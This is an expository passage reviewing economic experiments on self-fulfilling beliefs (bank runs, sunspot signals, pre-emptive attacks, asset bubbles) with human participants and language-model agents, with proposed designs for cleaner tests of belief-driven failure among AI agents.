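In theory, a sunspot equilibrium exists in all three versions, but people largely ignored the forecast when waiting was safe and when it was very risky. They followed it in the middle version, where it was hard to guess what the others would do. Arifovic and Jiang had expected this pattern because of an earlier experiment without forecasts. Groups in that experiment reliably avoided runs if at most half of the depositors had to wait for waiting to pay off, and reliably ran if at least 80 per cent had to. At 60 or 70 per cent, results varied widely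 from group to group.

The middle version is the best evidence so far that beliefs alone can cause a group of people to fail. The same payoffs supported a good and a bad outcome, and four groups moved back and forth between them for 50 periods although only the forecast changed. In the other two sessions, people followed the forecast for the first 20 to 26 periods, but too few returned to waiting when the forecast was low, and both groups ended up close to a permanent run.

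The forecasts also helped some groups. In the middle version, a depositor who thinks every number of withdrawals by the other nine is equally likely expects 0.97 from waiting and 1.40 from withdrawing. By the reasoning used for global games, these groups should therefore run regardless of the forecast. But four of them reached the good outcome, or came close to it, whenever a low forecast gave them a reason to expect it.

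The experiment has two weaknesses. Before the 50 periods that counted, participants played six practice periods in which the experimenters set the number of withdrawals so that every forecast came true. Participants had read that the forecasts were random, but then saw them come true six times in a row. Arifovic and Jiang also didn't ask participants what they expected. Some may have withdrawn because they thought the others would react to the forecast, and some because they suspected that the forecast was informed.

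In the version with the lowest promised payment, only 3 per cent of choices agreed with a forecast of high withdrawals, which rules out the explanation that players simply obeyed the forecast. Fehr and colleagues describe a similar result by Beugnot and colleagues, whose players chose between "work" and "strike" after seeing one of the two words announced at random. Working was more profitable and safer, and groups did not learn to strike when "strike" was announced.

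### Recording what people expect

In an experiment by Arifovic and colleagues, each participant's decision is a forecast, so the researchers have a record of what participants expected. Each of six people runs a firm that is more productive when the other firms employ more workers. A participant predicts the other firms' average employment, and the computer then hires the number of workers that would be most profitable if the prediction were right. Employment can settle at 6.25, where each firm earns about 3.1, or at 16, where each earns 8. A third steady state exists at about 12.5, but learners would move away from it. Before each period, participants see an announcement, chosen at random, of either high or low employment.

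The two outer steady states and the sunspot equilibrium that switches between them are all learnable, so learning theory allows any of the three results, depending on where beliefs start. All three seem to have occurred. Of the 12 sessions, nine followed the announcements, two drifted to low employment and one appeared to be settling at high employment. Six sessions paid people only for accurate predictions, so low employment did not reduce their earnings, and five of these followed the announcements. The other six paid people for their firm's profit, and four of these followed the announcements. Those four groups cut employment when the announcement was low, even though everyone would have earned more if employment had stayed high.

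Groups found it harder to switch to high employment than to low. If fewer than five of the six people predict high employment, those who do see the others fall short of their prediction and tend to lower it next time. In the session that Arifovic and colleagues analyse most closely, people needed several stretches of high announcements to learn to move together.

The experimenters again used six practice periods to link announcements and outcomes, so these results come from groups that already had a reason to take the announcements seriously. They also did not test a sunspot equilibrium that is unstable according to learning theory, such as one that switches between the middle and high steady states. The experiment therefore shows that people can follow a learnable sunspot, but not that they followed it because it was learnable.

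People made much better forecasts when they were paid for accuracy than when they were paid for profit. When the announcement was high, 62 per cent of predictions were close to 16 in the sessions where people were paid for accuracy, against 29 per cent where they were paid for profit. Any prediction above 13 led the computer to hire the same 16 workers, so people paid for profit had no reason to be exact. An experimenter who infers beliefs from profitable actions may therefore get only a rough idea of them.

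### What a test on AI agents would need

An experiment on AI agents can copy the bank-run design and fix its weaknesses. It could use the case of the ten agents that share a computing service as the game, and the coloured light as the signal.

The payoffs, the capacity and the rules must stay the same from round to round and appear in full in each agent's instructions. But a test that uses only one capacity could easily miss the effect, because the results with people suggest that a signal works only when the others' choices are hard to predict. If the service can handle six reservations, it keeps working as long as four of the ten agents wait, and human groups would probably ignore the light. If it can handle only three, seven must wait, which is about the share at which Arifovic and Jiang's depositors followed the forecast. Their experiment used different payoffs, so this comparison is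 only a rough guide.

The agents must also know that the light is irrelevant. The experimenter should tell them how its colour is chosen, check that they can explain this, and leave out practice rounds with arranged results. To test separately whether earlier experience matters, the experimenter can give some groups a history in which red lights and failures coincided. The order of colours should be random, unlike the blinking square's, and should differ between groups. Arifovic and Jiang used one sequence for all 18 sessions, so any peculiarity in it affected every group.

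To measure beliefs separately from actions, the experimenter would ask each agent, before it acts, to state the probability that the service will fail, and would score the answer for accuracy. In a belief-driven failure, this probability rises when the light turns red, the agents whose estimate is above one half reserve, and the service then fails as they predicted. If the agents reserve on red but their estimates don't change, something other than a change in these beliefs is causing them to reserve. Some groups should act without being asked, because the question itself might influence the choice.

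A language model may also treat a red light as a hint about what the experimenter wants. To check, the experimenter can keep the wording and the light but give each agent its own service, so that one agent's choice no longer affects another. Agents that still reserve on red are responding to the colour, not to what they expect the others to do. Swapping the colours' roles in half the groups would show whether the result depends on red's usual association with danger.

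The number of agents in such a test is a poor measure of how much evidence it provides. Arifovic and Jiang had 180 participants, but people in the same session influence each other, so their statistical comparison uses six session averages for each version of the game. Groups of AI agents may be even less independent. If every group consists of copies of one model, even a hundred sessions show only how that model behaves. Finding out whether the result is more general requires testing other models.

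## Experiments with language-model agents: bank runs and pre-emptive moves

In 2026, several researchers had language models play games in which an agent has reason to withdraw its money, or to attack, if it expects the others to do so. None of the experiments combined a random signal with separately recorded forecasts, which a full test of belief-driven failure would require. But they show how often groups of models end up with the bad outcome, and in some cases the payoffs are clear enough to work out whether the same agents could have sustained a better one.

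### Depositors, creditors and backers

*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) presents three simulated financial games, called FRAIL. In the bank-run game, fifteen agents have deposits of about 1 each, and the game lasts up to twelve rounds. In each round, every remaining depositor reports a probability of withdrawing, and the software uses that probability to decide at random whether it withdraws. A depositor gets 1 by withdrawing, or 1.114 by staying until the end if the bank survives. The bank has little cash, so it soon has to pay for withdrawals by selling assets for 0.85 that would have been worth 1.131 at maturity. It fails if it cannot pay or if its remaining assets would no longer cover its debts. The remaining depositors then share what is left.

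In the debt game, eight creditors have each lent 1 to a borrower. Two loans first fall due in each of rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7. A creditor whose loan is due either demands repayment or extends the loan by a round. A creditor who keeps extending to the end of round 7 receives 1.149 if the borrower survives. The borrower's assets start to mature only in round 4, and selling them early brings in 70 per cent of their value.

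In the third game, fifteen backers can each pledge 1 to a crowdfunding project that needs fourteen pledges within nine rounds. Backers get 1.15 if the project launches. If it doesn't, they get their pledges back but miss out on interest of 3 per cent a round.

Seven models played each game five times, with copies of a single model in all the roles. The agents could not communicate, and they saw only their own position and the overall state of the bank, borrower or campaign at the end of the previous round. The bank failed in 77 per cent of these episodes and the borrower in 83 per cent, while 23 per cent of the projects did not launch. The table shows how many of the five episodes ended well:

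| Model | Bank survived | Borrower paid everyone | Project launched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| MiniMax M3 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Every model faced the same finances, so differences between the models must explain why DeepSeek's bank always survived and four other models' banks never did. A general tendency to stay calm doesn't explain DeepSeek's result, because its borrower failed every time. Claude Sonnet's bank always failed, but its borrower did better than any other model's. Developers therefore can't assume that a model tested in one such game will behave similarly in another.

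Five episodes are too few for finer comparisons. Fu and colleagues calculate that no successes in five is compatible with a true success rate of up to 43 per cent, and five successes with a rate as low as 57 per cent. They also had to run DeepSeek at a low reasoning effort because it often failed to finish its reasoning at its usual setting, and this may have affected its results.

### Could the bank have survived?

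A failure can be belief-driven only if both outcomes are equilibria. Fu and colleagues list the bank's finances in full, so this is easy to check. If everyone stays, the bank ends with 18.17 to pay the 16.71 it owes. Once the cash is gone, each withdrawal forces the bank to sell assets that would have been worth 1.33, while removing a debt of only 1.114. The bank becomes insolvent after 8.48 units of withdrawals, so with equal deposits it survives eight withdrawals but not nine.

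A depositor that expects the others to stay does best to stay, because staying pays 1.114 and withdrawing pays 1. Staying is still best if it expects eight others to leave. If it expects all the others to leave, it should try to leave too. The bank processes at most 3.75 units a round, so nine depositors get out by the third round, the bank fails and the other six get about 0.82 each. A depositor that stayed would certainly be one of those six. Everyone staying and everyone trying to leave are therefore both equilibria. A depositor that is sure of getting out in time should withdraw only if it thinks the chance of failure is above about 39 per cent.

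The good equilibrium in the debt game is much more fragile. Given the listed figures, any two repayments before round 4 make the borrower insolvent, and 26 of the 29 failures happened before that round. Even slight doubt about a few other creditors therefore gives a creditor reason to demand repayment.

Fu and colleagues also tested four of the models in a version of the game where the bank had better finances. By the same arithmetic, it now took twelve withdrawals to break the bank, so it would survive if at least four of the fifteen depositors waited. The bank still failed in 17 of 20 episodes, compared with 19 of 20 for these models under the original finances. In an earlier experiment that Arifovic and Jiang drew on, groups of people reliably avoided runs when the bank's survival required no more than half of the depositors to wait. Those people had more to gain by waiting, so the comparison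 is loose, but it suggests that the models' behaviour caused these failures more than the bank's weakness did.

It is unclear whether the agents' expectations were the reason. Fu and colleagues recorded how likely each agent was to withdraw, but not what it thought the others would do. They also didn't change the agents' beliefs while keeping everything else the same, so FRAIL meets the first condition for a belief-driven failure but does not test the third.

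### Small probabilities and a warning in the prompt

Some runs may have started because of the way agents report their decisions, as probabilities of withdrawing. An agent that maximises its expected payoff has a reason to report a probability between 0 and 100 per cent only if withdrawing and staying are worth exactly the same. Language models often report one anyway, and in FRAIL the risk of a run accumulates because the software draws again every round. If all fifteen depositors reported 7 per cent each time, the bank would fail within twelve rounds about 55 per cent of the time. The depositors could hardly foresee this, because Fu and colleagues did not tell them how many rounds there would be.

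Hedging alone does not explain the results. If every depositor reported a 12 per cent chance of withdrawing in every round, the bank with the better finances would fail in about half of the episodes, but it failed much more often. In the original version, the average reported probability also climbed towards 53 per cent as the game went on. Chance withdrawals in the first rounds may have started a run that the remaining agents joined deliberately. Fu and colleagues suggest a version in which agents choose an action outright, which would settle whether they withdraw deliberately.

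Every depositor's prompt also included a reminder that heavy withdrawals in earlier rounds "may indicate elevated risk". This is true in the game, since withdrawals weaken the bank. But an agent might take it to mean that the others know something bad about the bank, although they all see the same accounts, and it would then be herding, at least in part. Removing the reminder from half of the episodes would show how much it affects the results.

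### Identical prompts, different expectations

A European Central Bank working paper gives more direct evidence on what such agents expect. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, asked copies of DeepSeek R1 to act as investors in a mutual fund. The fund has 50 investors, and 30 of them decide once, at the same time, whether to redeem their shares. Redeeming pays 1. If W investors redeem, staying pays

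2θ · (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

where θ measures the strength of the fund's investments. Anand and colleagues proved that if θ lies between 0.5 and about 0.77, it is an equilibrium for all 30 to redeem and also for all 30 to stay.

Outside this range, the agents all did what the theory predicts. Inside it, some stayed and others redeemed, even though they had identical prompts and the researchers had set the model's randomness to zero. Tiny numerical differences between separate calls to the model sent its reasoning in different directions. A second language model read each agent's reasoning and classified what the agent expected of the others. When θ was 0.55, agents stayed if they expected the others to settle on the better outcome. They redeemed if they expected caution, thought both actions equally likely, or looked only at the worst case.

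The agents seldom misjudged the payoffs. In a version where the fund might default, they worked out almost exactly how many redemptions would make staying a mistake. The agents that redeemed therefore differed from those that stayed mostly in what they expected the others to do. But a split between redeeming and staying is not an equilibrium here, because some of those expectations had to be wrong. Anand and colleagues also observed the beliefs without manipulating them.

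Such a split could do more damage in a game with several rounds. If a third of FRAIL's depositors left in the first round because they happened to be pessimistic, the rest would see a weaker bank in the second and have more reason to leave. This might explain why FRAIL's banks usually collapsed while the fund's investors only partly redeemed, though the studies also used different models and payoffs.

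Anand and colleagues then gave each agent its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ, as in a global game. In the case they examined most closely, all 30 agents now reasoned that the others would redeem below some threshold, and on average redemptions closely followed the predicted threshold. Private noise helped these agents form compatible expectations, as Carlsson and van Damme's theory implies. However, the prompt described the signals much as a textbook on global games would, so the model may have recognised the problem and recalled its solution.

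They ran the same game with simpler agents that learned by trial and error. These learners always settled on one outcome, but when the fund could default, they learned from occasional losses to redeem even when staying was clearly better. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) describes the learners as prone to extreme run-like behaviour and the language models as less prone to runs but unpredictable.

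Language models are also trained on many accounts of bank runs, including news stories in which everybody rushes to withdraw, so a model playing a worried depositor may just be continuing a familiar story. When Anand and colleagues replaced the investors and their fund with "participants" who choose action A or B, fewer agents chose the equivalent of redeeming, and more of them predicted that the others would reach the better outcome. The researchers suspect that training on human feedback has the side effect of making models more averse to risk when money is mentioned. Stories about runs in the training data could also explain the result, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Wording affects choices outside finance too. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, a 2026 study of coordination games, GPT models played differently when the researchers changed only the names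 of the actions.

A label may change agents' behavior by changing their beliefs about what other agents will do, or by changing how much risk they accept regardless of those beliefs. To tell which has happened, experimenters would need to record the agents' forecasts of one another's actions under each wording.

### Why promises worked better than payments

Fu and colleagues tested three ways for agents to commit themselves to staying. In the first, the bank, borrower or project founder offers payments to agents that promise to stay. The second has the same central player ask for unpaid promises, which an agent can cancel with one round's notice. In the third, the participants form a coalition of their own. A bank depositor that wants to leave the coalition must wait three rounds and can never rejoin. The software enforces all these commitments. Out of 35 episodes for each combination, these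 ended well:

| Type of commitment | Bank survived | Borrower paid everyone | Project launched |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 6 | 27 |
| Paid | 19 | 18 | 34 |
| Unpaid, requested by the central player | 25 | 22 | 30 |
| Unpaid, through a coalition | 26 | 20 | 30 |

Coalitions cut the bank's failure rate from 77 to 26 per cent. Unpaid promises to the bank did worse by only one episode, so the evidence doesn't favour either method. Both clearly did better than payments.

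Commitments help because the bank can survive the departure of eight of its fifteen depositors. Once seven have bound themselves to stay, the others do best to stay too, whatever they expect each other to do, so a run is no longer an equilibrium. This resembles deposit insurance, except that the depositors provide the guarantee themselves. In the first round alone, coalitions bound an average of 6.35 units of deposits, just short of the 6.52 that would make the bank safe.

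Payments worked less well because a promised payment is a debt. If the bank agrees to pay five depositors 0.05 each for their commitments, it fails at the eighth withdrawal instead of the ninth. Banks therefore made few offers and secured commitments for an average of 8.9 units of deposits, compared with 10.2 through unpaid promises and 11.9 through coalitions. In crowdfunding, where failure does less damage, paid commitments led to the most launches, but projects launched hardly any earlier than they did without commitments.

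Early promises matter most because later ones cannot undo the sales that paid for earlier withdrawals. When agents had committed more than 45 per cent of the funds within three rounds, 82 per cent of episodes succeeded, compared with 37 per cent when they had committed 10 per cent or less. Part of this gap may arise because models that readily commit are also less inclined to withdraw. Fu and colleagues also point out that their mechanisms gave agents more timely information, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of making a binding promise from the effect of learning that others had made one.

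Joining a coalition is also a coordination problem, because a depositor that commits when too few others do gives up its chance to withdraw in time. Coalitions saved the bank in only one of ten episodes when the depositors were GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, but in every episode with the other five models.

### Depositors that read one another's posts

FRAIL's depositors could influence each other only through withdrawals, unless they had a way to commit. In *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, Rajan and Ruaño (2026) let depositors communicate through social media as well. They simulated Silicon Valley Bank, First Republic and a safer regional bank, each with 50 depositors played by GPT-4.1 mini. In every round, each depositor saw its bank's accounts, an estimate of the bank's probability of default, the latest withdrawal rate and posts by its contacts. It then stayed or withdrew, and could also write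 a post.

Rajan and Ruaño based the banks on public accounts and the network on Twitter activity during the 2023 crisis. They report bank-by-bank results for only one full language-model run. In that run, Silicon Valley Bank failed after losing 30 per cent of its deposits, First Republic failed after losing 40 per cent, and the regional bank lost 6 per cent and survived.

The researchers also varied the links between the banks, running each setting 20 times. First Republic never failed when all links were off. It failed in 20 per cent of runs when some depositors had accounts at both troubled banks, in 65 per cent when depositors could also read each other's posts, and in 85 per cent when alarm about Silicon Valley Bank also raised First Republic's displayed probability of default. Posts without shared depositors led to failure in only 5 per cent of runs. Contagion thus seems to depend on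 both shared depositors, who carry the alarm to another bank, and a network that spreads it there.

Under the rules that Rajan and Ruaño describe, the displayed probability of default affects whether a bank fails only through depositors' reactions to it. Switching on the spread of alarm therefore comes close to changing beliefs alone, but the difference between 65 and 85 per cent is only 13 runs against 17, which could easily be chance. The displayed probability was also not a sunspot, because depositors had been told that it measured risk.

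There are other reasons for caution. In the prompt they print, Rajan and Ruaño tell the model that it is acting "during a possible bank run" and that the depositor is more likely to withdraw if its neighbours are worried, so the instructions themselves cause some of the contagion. The prompt mentions no interest or other reward for staying. A depositor with nothing to gain by staying should withdraw at the slightest doubt, so it is hard to call everyone staying a secure equilibrium. Rajan and Ruaño also found much the same pattern when they replaced the language model with a simple formula, so the results reveal more about networks and bank rules than about how language models form expectations.

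Rajan and Ruaño see their model as an alternative to sunspots, which they regard as useless for explaining real runs. They argue that because nobody can foresee a sunspot, a supervisor cannot measure it, include it in a stress test or respond to it except with blunt measures such as full insurance. Economists tend to invoke sunspots only after a crisis. Supervisors can at least try to measure how much two banks' depositors overlap and how quickly alarm spreads between them.

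This is a good objection to explaining a particular crisis by a sunspot that nobody observed. It is weaker in a laboratory, where the experimenter chooses the signal, and Arifovic and Jiang have shown that people sometimes follow such a signal. A model of how alarm spreads also does not establish whether the bank would have survived if depositors had been calmer.

Their criticism of global games is less convincing. They report that the theory predicts withdrawals by more than 99 per cent of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors, far above the actual figure. But they put the bank's strength at 0.93, and in their formula a depositor withdraws if their signal of that strength is below 0.251. With the small signal errors they assume, almost nobody would withdraw.

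### Attacking before the other does

A bank run is defensive, but fear of what others will do can also be a reason to attack first. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had two agents repeatedly choose between attacking and doing nothing. The first attack ends the game. The prompt ranks the outcomes from best to worst without giving numbers: attacking alone, peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing.

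Within a single period, this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which attacking is better whatever the other agent does. Peace can be an equilibrium only because attacking early ends a valuable series of peaceful periods. Without numbers, nobody can calculate whether those periods are valuable enough to deter an attack, so the first condition for a belief-driven failure is plausible here but not established.

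Chupilkin compared this game with three variants. One added a third agent, another told the two agents that there would be exactly ten periods, and another let them send public messages. Each model played each variant 20 times against copies of itself. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in an attack:

| Model | Basic game | Three agents | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
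| GPT-5 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Gemini | 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 95 | 100 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| Average | 65 | 81 | 100 | 42.5 |

The variant with a known end changed only what the agents knew, because no game ever lasted more than ten periods. Attacking is best in a known last period, which gives each agent a reason to attack one period earlier, and so on back to the start. Several agents explicitly reasoned this way. Their attacks were not a belief-driven failure, since peace was no longer an equilibrium.

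In the basic game, GPT-5's stated reason for attacking was to rule out the worst payoff, while Claude Sonnet's stated aim was to find out whether cooperation could last. Using keywords, Chupilkin classed 28 per cent of the agents' private explanations as precautionary or pre-emptive. The share rose to 34 per cent in games with three agents, where each agent faced two others that might attack first.

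These percentages are hard to interpret because a peaceful game produces twenty explanations, while a game that ends at once produces only two. The 28 peaceful basic games account for about 560 of roughly 670 explanations, so the percentages mostly reflect agents that never attacked. GPT-5's argument also does not depend on a forecast, since an agent that always guards against the worst case will attack even if it thinks the other is very unlikely to. Agents that attacked because they expected an attack were often wrong. In 25 of the 52 basic games that ended in an attack, the other agent did nothing.

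Public messages reduced attacks, but apparently not because of their content. Almost all attacks came in the first period, in 51 of the 80 basic games and 33 of the 80 games with public messages. Each agent writes its message when it chooses its action, and the other agent reads it only in the next period, so the content of the messages cannot have prevented any first-period attacks. Agents in the basic game also filled in a message field, but nobody else saw it, so the main difference in the first period was that agents now knew the other would read what they wrote. They may have expected the other agent to hold back because the two could communicate later. The mention of public messages may also have made cooperation seem the appropriate response.

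## Experiments with language-model agents: forecasts that move what they forecast

In the bank-run games, researchers mostly had to infer what agents expected. In other experiments, they ask agents for forecasts, and those forecasts, or the trades based on them, determine a price or a turnout. Researchers can then check whether a shared belief affects the outcome and whether the outcome confirms the belief.

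### When a forecast nearly confirms itself

A market has *positive feedback* if higher forecasts raise the price, as when investors buy a share because they expect it to rise. It has *negative feedback* if higher forecasts lower the price, as when farmers who expect a good price plant more and create a glut. In *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025) used one equation for each kind, taken from a 2009 experiment with people:

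Positive feedback: price = (20/21) × (average forecast + 3)

Negative feedback: price = (20/21) × (123 − average forecast)

A small random disturbance is added to both. Six participants forecast the price for 50 rounds without seeing one another's forecasts. A perfect forecast earns 1,300 points, and earnings fall with the square of the error until they reach zero at an error of 7. Leaving out the disturbance, shared forecasts have these results:

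| Forecast by all six | Price, positive feedback | Points each | Price, negative feedback | Points each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 1,300 | 60 | 1,300 |
| 64 | 63.8 | 1,299 | 56.2 | 0 |
| 80 | 79.0 | 1,276 | 41.0 | 0 |
| 120 | 117.1 | 1,083 | 2.9 | 0 |

With negative feedback, a shared forecast even slightly above 60 is badly wrong, and every agent notices. When feedback is positive, the price misses the forecast by only one twenty-first of the forecast's distance from 60, so six agents who all forecast 80 are off by less than 1 and earn 98 per cent of the maximum.

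A price of 80 is not a second equilibrium, even though forecasts of 80 are almost right. Each agent would do slightly better with a lower forecast, and if all of them forecast the last price, the price's distance from 60 halves about every 14 rounds. The slope of the rule that turns forecasts into prices is 0.95, just below the threshold of 1. An observer could easily miss the difference, because in a market at 63 the forecasts are wrong by only 0.14, while the random disturbance has a standard deviation of 0.5.

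Large swings can also occur with only one equilibrium. Suppose each agent forecasts the last price plus β times its latest change. With positive feedback, the price eventually settles at 60 if β is below 1.05, but swings ever more widely if β is higher. The people in the 2009 experiment had an average β of 0.67 with positive feedback and about zero with negative feedback.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues replaced the people with copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which they queried in early 2024. With negative feedback, GPT-4 reached 60 in 10 to 15 rounds and GPT-3.5 in about 25, while people usually took ten or fewer. With positive feedback, GPT-4 soon settled slightly above 60, while GPT-3.5 produced long, slow swings. Both models followed trends only when feedback was positive, GPT-4 about as strongly as people and GPT-3.5 more strongly. The instructions told the models which kind of market they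 were in, so they did not have to infer it from prices.

Memory mattered more than the randomness of the models' output. Every agent saw the full price history, but the researchers varied how many of its own earlier answers, including the reasoning, it could reread. GPT-4 converged in both markets when it could reread three or five answers, and in neither when it could reread only one. An operator might well shorten an agent's memory to save money without considering the effect on prices.

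In one bubble among GPT-3.5 agents, the price stopped rising when one agent cut its forecast by 2.5, even though the agent had written that the price would keep rising. The other agents later lowered their forecasts too. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attribute the cut to random variation in the model's output. An agent's explanation therefore does not always match the forecast it acts on.

### Bubbles that outrun the forecasts

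Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, studied a market in which agents have to look one round further ahead:

price today = (average forecast for tomorrow + 3) / 1.05

The 3 is the average dividend on a share, and cash earns 5 per cent interest, so a share is worth 3/0.05, or 60. Agents know the dividend and the interest rate but not the equation.

In this market, forecasts other than 60 can be exactly right. For the price to be 80 this round, agents must expect 81 next round. For that forecast to be right, they must then expect 82.05 for the round after. The price's distance from 60 grows by 5 per cent a round, and economists call such a path a *rational bubble*. It cannot last if prices have a known limit. This market bans forecasts above 1,000, but agents learn of the limit only when they try to exceed it.

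Saxena and colleagues tested 15 models, each in markets of six copies, with between 6 and 20 runs per model. They counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three rounds:

| Result | Models |
|---|---|
| Bubble in every run | o3-mini, o3, OLMO-Think, Qwen3-14B |
| Bubble in 40 per cent of runs | Qwen3-32B |
| Price at or very near 60 | GPT-5 Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-3-Flash |
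| No bubble, but mostly biased forecasts | GPT-4.1, GPT-4o Mini, Gemma, Qwen2.5, OLMO-Instruct, R1-Llama, R1-Qwen |

In the original experiment, five of six groups of people produced bubbles. Their bubbles peaked after about 16 rounds, compared with about seven for Qwen3-14B, and then collapsed faster than the model's.

Most of the models' bubbles grew too fast to be rational. A rational bubble that starts at 80 reaches only about 289 after 50 rounds, but the highest prices in the markets of o3-mini, OLMO-Think and Qwen3-14B averaged more than 900. According to the equation, if the price is 80 today, the agents' average forecast for tomorrow must have been 81. If tomorrow's price turns out to be 100, that forecast was 19 too low. Agents in a fast bubble therefore keep underestimating the price, raising their forecasts and driving the price up further. This self-reinforcing error does not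 meet the second condition for a belief-driven failure, that expectations are correct. o3 may be an exception, since only one of its six bubbles demonstrably grew faster than a rational bubble would.

Saxena and colleagues suggest that bubbles need models of moderate ability, which can project an accelerating trend but do not work out that the share is worth 60. When they switched off Qwen3-14B's reasoning, its bubbles disappeared. Training data may have helped the models that stayed near 60. When asked about the instructions, all three identified either the original experiment or its main result, and Gemini-3-Flash sometimes cited the price equation, which nobody had given it. But o3 also recognised the experiment and still produced a bubble every time, so recognition alone was not enough to prevent one.

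### What agents do when others follow the trend

A model's behaviour among its own copies is a poor guide to its behaviour alongside other models. Saxena and colleagues put six different models in one market: two that always formed bubbles when trading only with their own copies, two that kept the price near 60, and two that did neither. They ran the market 50 times, changing only the random seed, and about half of the runs produced a bubble. In 12 per cent of runs, the price was fairly calm for 25 rounds before a bubble formed.

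The fundamentals were identical in all 50 runs, so small chance differences in forecasts were enough to determine whether the market stayed calm or formed a bubble. This result resembles the third condition, that a change of belief alone moves the outcome. But it doesn't establish two equilibria, because the forecasts in a fast bubble are wrong. It also comes from only one mixture of models.

To see how a single agent adapts, the researchers placed one GPT-5 Mini or one Gemini-3-Flash among five copies of Qwen3-14B. Each began by forecasting 60, lost points and switched to following the trend. They were right to switch, because a correct forecast in this market depends on what the others forecast, and the other five agents were pushing the price towards 900.

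GPT-5 Mini switched gradually, at first mixing its estimate of the share's value with the trend. Gemini-3-Flash tried to work out how the others were forecasting and predicted their next move. It earned an average of 536 points a round, against 320 for GPT-5 Mini. It also made the market less stable:

| Market | Rounds from start of bubble to peak | Rounds from peak to half the peak price |
|---|---|---|
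| Six Qwen3-14B | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| Five Qwen3-14B, one GPT-5 Mini | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Five Qwen3-14B, one Gemini-3-Flash | 6.1 | 5.9 |

Neither agent prevented a bubble. A single agent's forecast makes up only one sixth of the average, so even an agent that kept forecasting 60 could have slowed the rise but not stopped it. Gemini-3-Flash is the clearest example in these experiments of an agent profiting from a belief about other agents' beliefs. A self-fulfilling prophecy among capable agents would need this kind of reasoning, though here Gemini-3-Flash used it to exploit the others' errors.

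### From forecasts to trades

In the markets above, a formula turns agents' forecasts directly into prices, whereas real traders can hold a belief without acting on it. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026), agents submitted both forecasts and orders to buy or sell. Each market had either 20 copies of one of 14 models or 24 agents split equally between two models. Every agent started with 100 units of cash and four shares, and trading lasted 20 periods. Shares paid an average dividend of 0.7, cash earned 5 per cent, and the experimenters bought back all shares at 14 at the end. They told agents in the instructions that a share was worth exactly 14 at all times.

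Agents know the final price, so they can reason back from it to the first period. Apart from the effect of a small bonus for accurate forecasts, correct expectations therefore support trade only at a price of 14. Yet on average, prices rose above 14 in the early periods and later fell back.

Recent price changes strongly influenced the agents' forecasts. After a 10 per cent rise in the latest period, they expected the return over the next ten periods to be about 4 to 6 percentage points higher. They also tended to trade on their forecasts. An agent that forecast a 10 per cent higher return over the shortest horizon was about 5 to 7 percentage points more likely to be a net buyer, if the estimates measure returns as fractions, as their size implies.

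Ouyang and Sui consider this link between forecasts and trades much tighter than the one found among human investors, but the human evidence comes from a survey of real portfolios, not from people trading in the same market. The agents also gave their forecasts and orders in a single answer, forecasts first. Ouyang and Sui point out that a language model conditions each word on those before it, so writing down a forecast may itself have pushed the order in the same direction. Agents that trade without being asked for a forecast might show a weaker link.

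Agents paid more than 14 for shares they had been told were worth 14. Ouyang and Sui had another language model score the agents' notes for twenty patterns of reasoning. When prices were above 14, agents more often wrote that shares were overpriced but that they planned to sell them to someone else at a higher price. An agent that reasons this way buys because of what it expects others to pay. The notes had some connection with behaviour, since agents whose plans leaned towards buying were about 20 percentage points more likely to be net buyers than agents whose plans were neutral.

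The researchers then added instructions that encouraged or discouraged each of these patterns, and gave the same instruction to every agent in a market. Their results carry no units but appear to be average prices:

| Pattern of reasoning | Encouraged | No added instruction | Discouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying overpriced shares to resell them | 22.0 | 17.0 | 15.4 |
| Following price trends | 22.3 | 17.0 | 15.4 |
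| Believing that a new era has begun | 22.5 | 17.0 | 14.9 |
| Projecting past prices forward | 20.2 | 17.0 | 14.7 |
| Copying other traders | 17.1 | 17.0 | 16.5 |

A few sentences in the prompt can thus move a whole market while dividends, interest and rules stay the same. Ouyang and Sui propose that regulators could require stabilising instructions in the prompts of commercial trading agents. A badly chosen sentence in a popular prompt template could also destabilise many agents at once.

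The instructions covered how agents should reason and trade as well as what to expect, so the experiment still doesn't isolate the effect of beliefs. A cleaner experiment would change only what each agent is told about the others' forecasts.

### Guessing how many others will join

Many services become more useful as more people use them. In *When Machines Meet Each Other*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents can predict participation in such a service. Each of 50 GPT-5 agents had a different personal value for joining, from 0 to 49, and got

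personal value + β × number of other participants − price

if it joined, where β is the strength of the network effect. Before deciding, each agent forecast how many would join. Economists call the benchmark a *fulfilled-expectations equilibrium*. All agents expect the same number of participants, and exactly that number join.

The agents did not reach it. With no history to draw on, they expected too few participants when the price was low and too many when it was high. They also disagreed with one another, although they were all copies of GPT-5. The typical error was 6.7 participants when β was 0.25 and 14.0 when it was 0.75.

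Seeing earlier rounds helped, especially when prices had moved steadily in one direction. The table shows the typical error with the shortest and the longest history:

| Order of prices | β = 0.25 | β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Steadily rising | 6.2 to 2.2 | 11.1 to 5.2 |
| Steadily falling | 9.0 to 2.5 | 17.2 to 5.0 |
| Alternating, with shrinking swings | 15.9 to 6.5 | 18.7 to 13.9 |
| Alternating, with growing swings | 17.2 to 4.3 | 18.7 to 9.1 |

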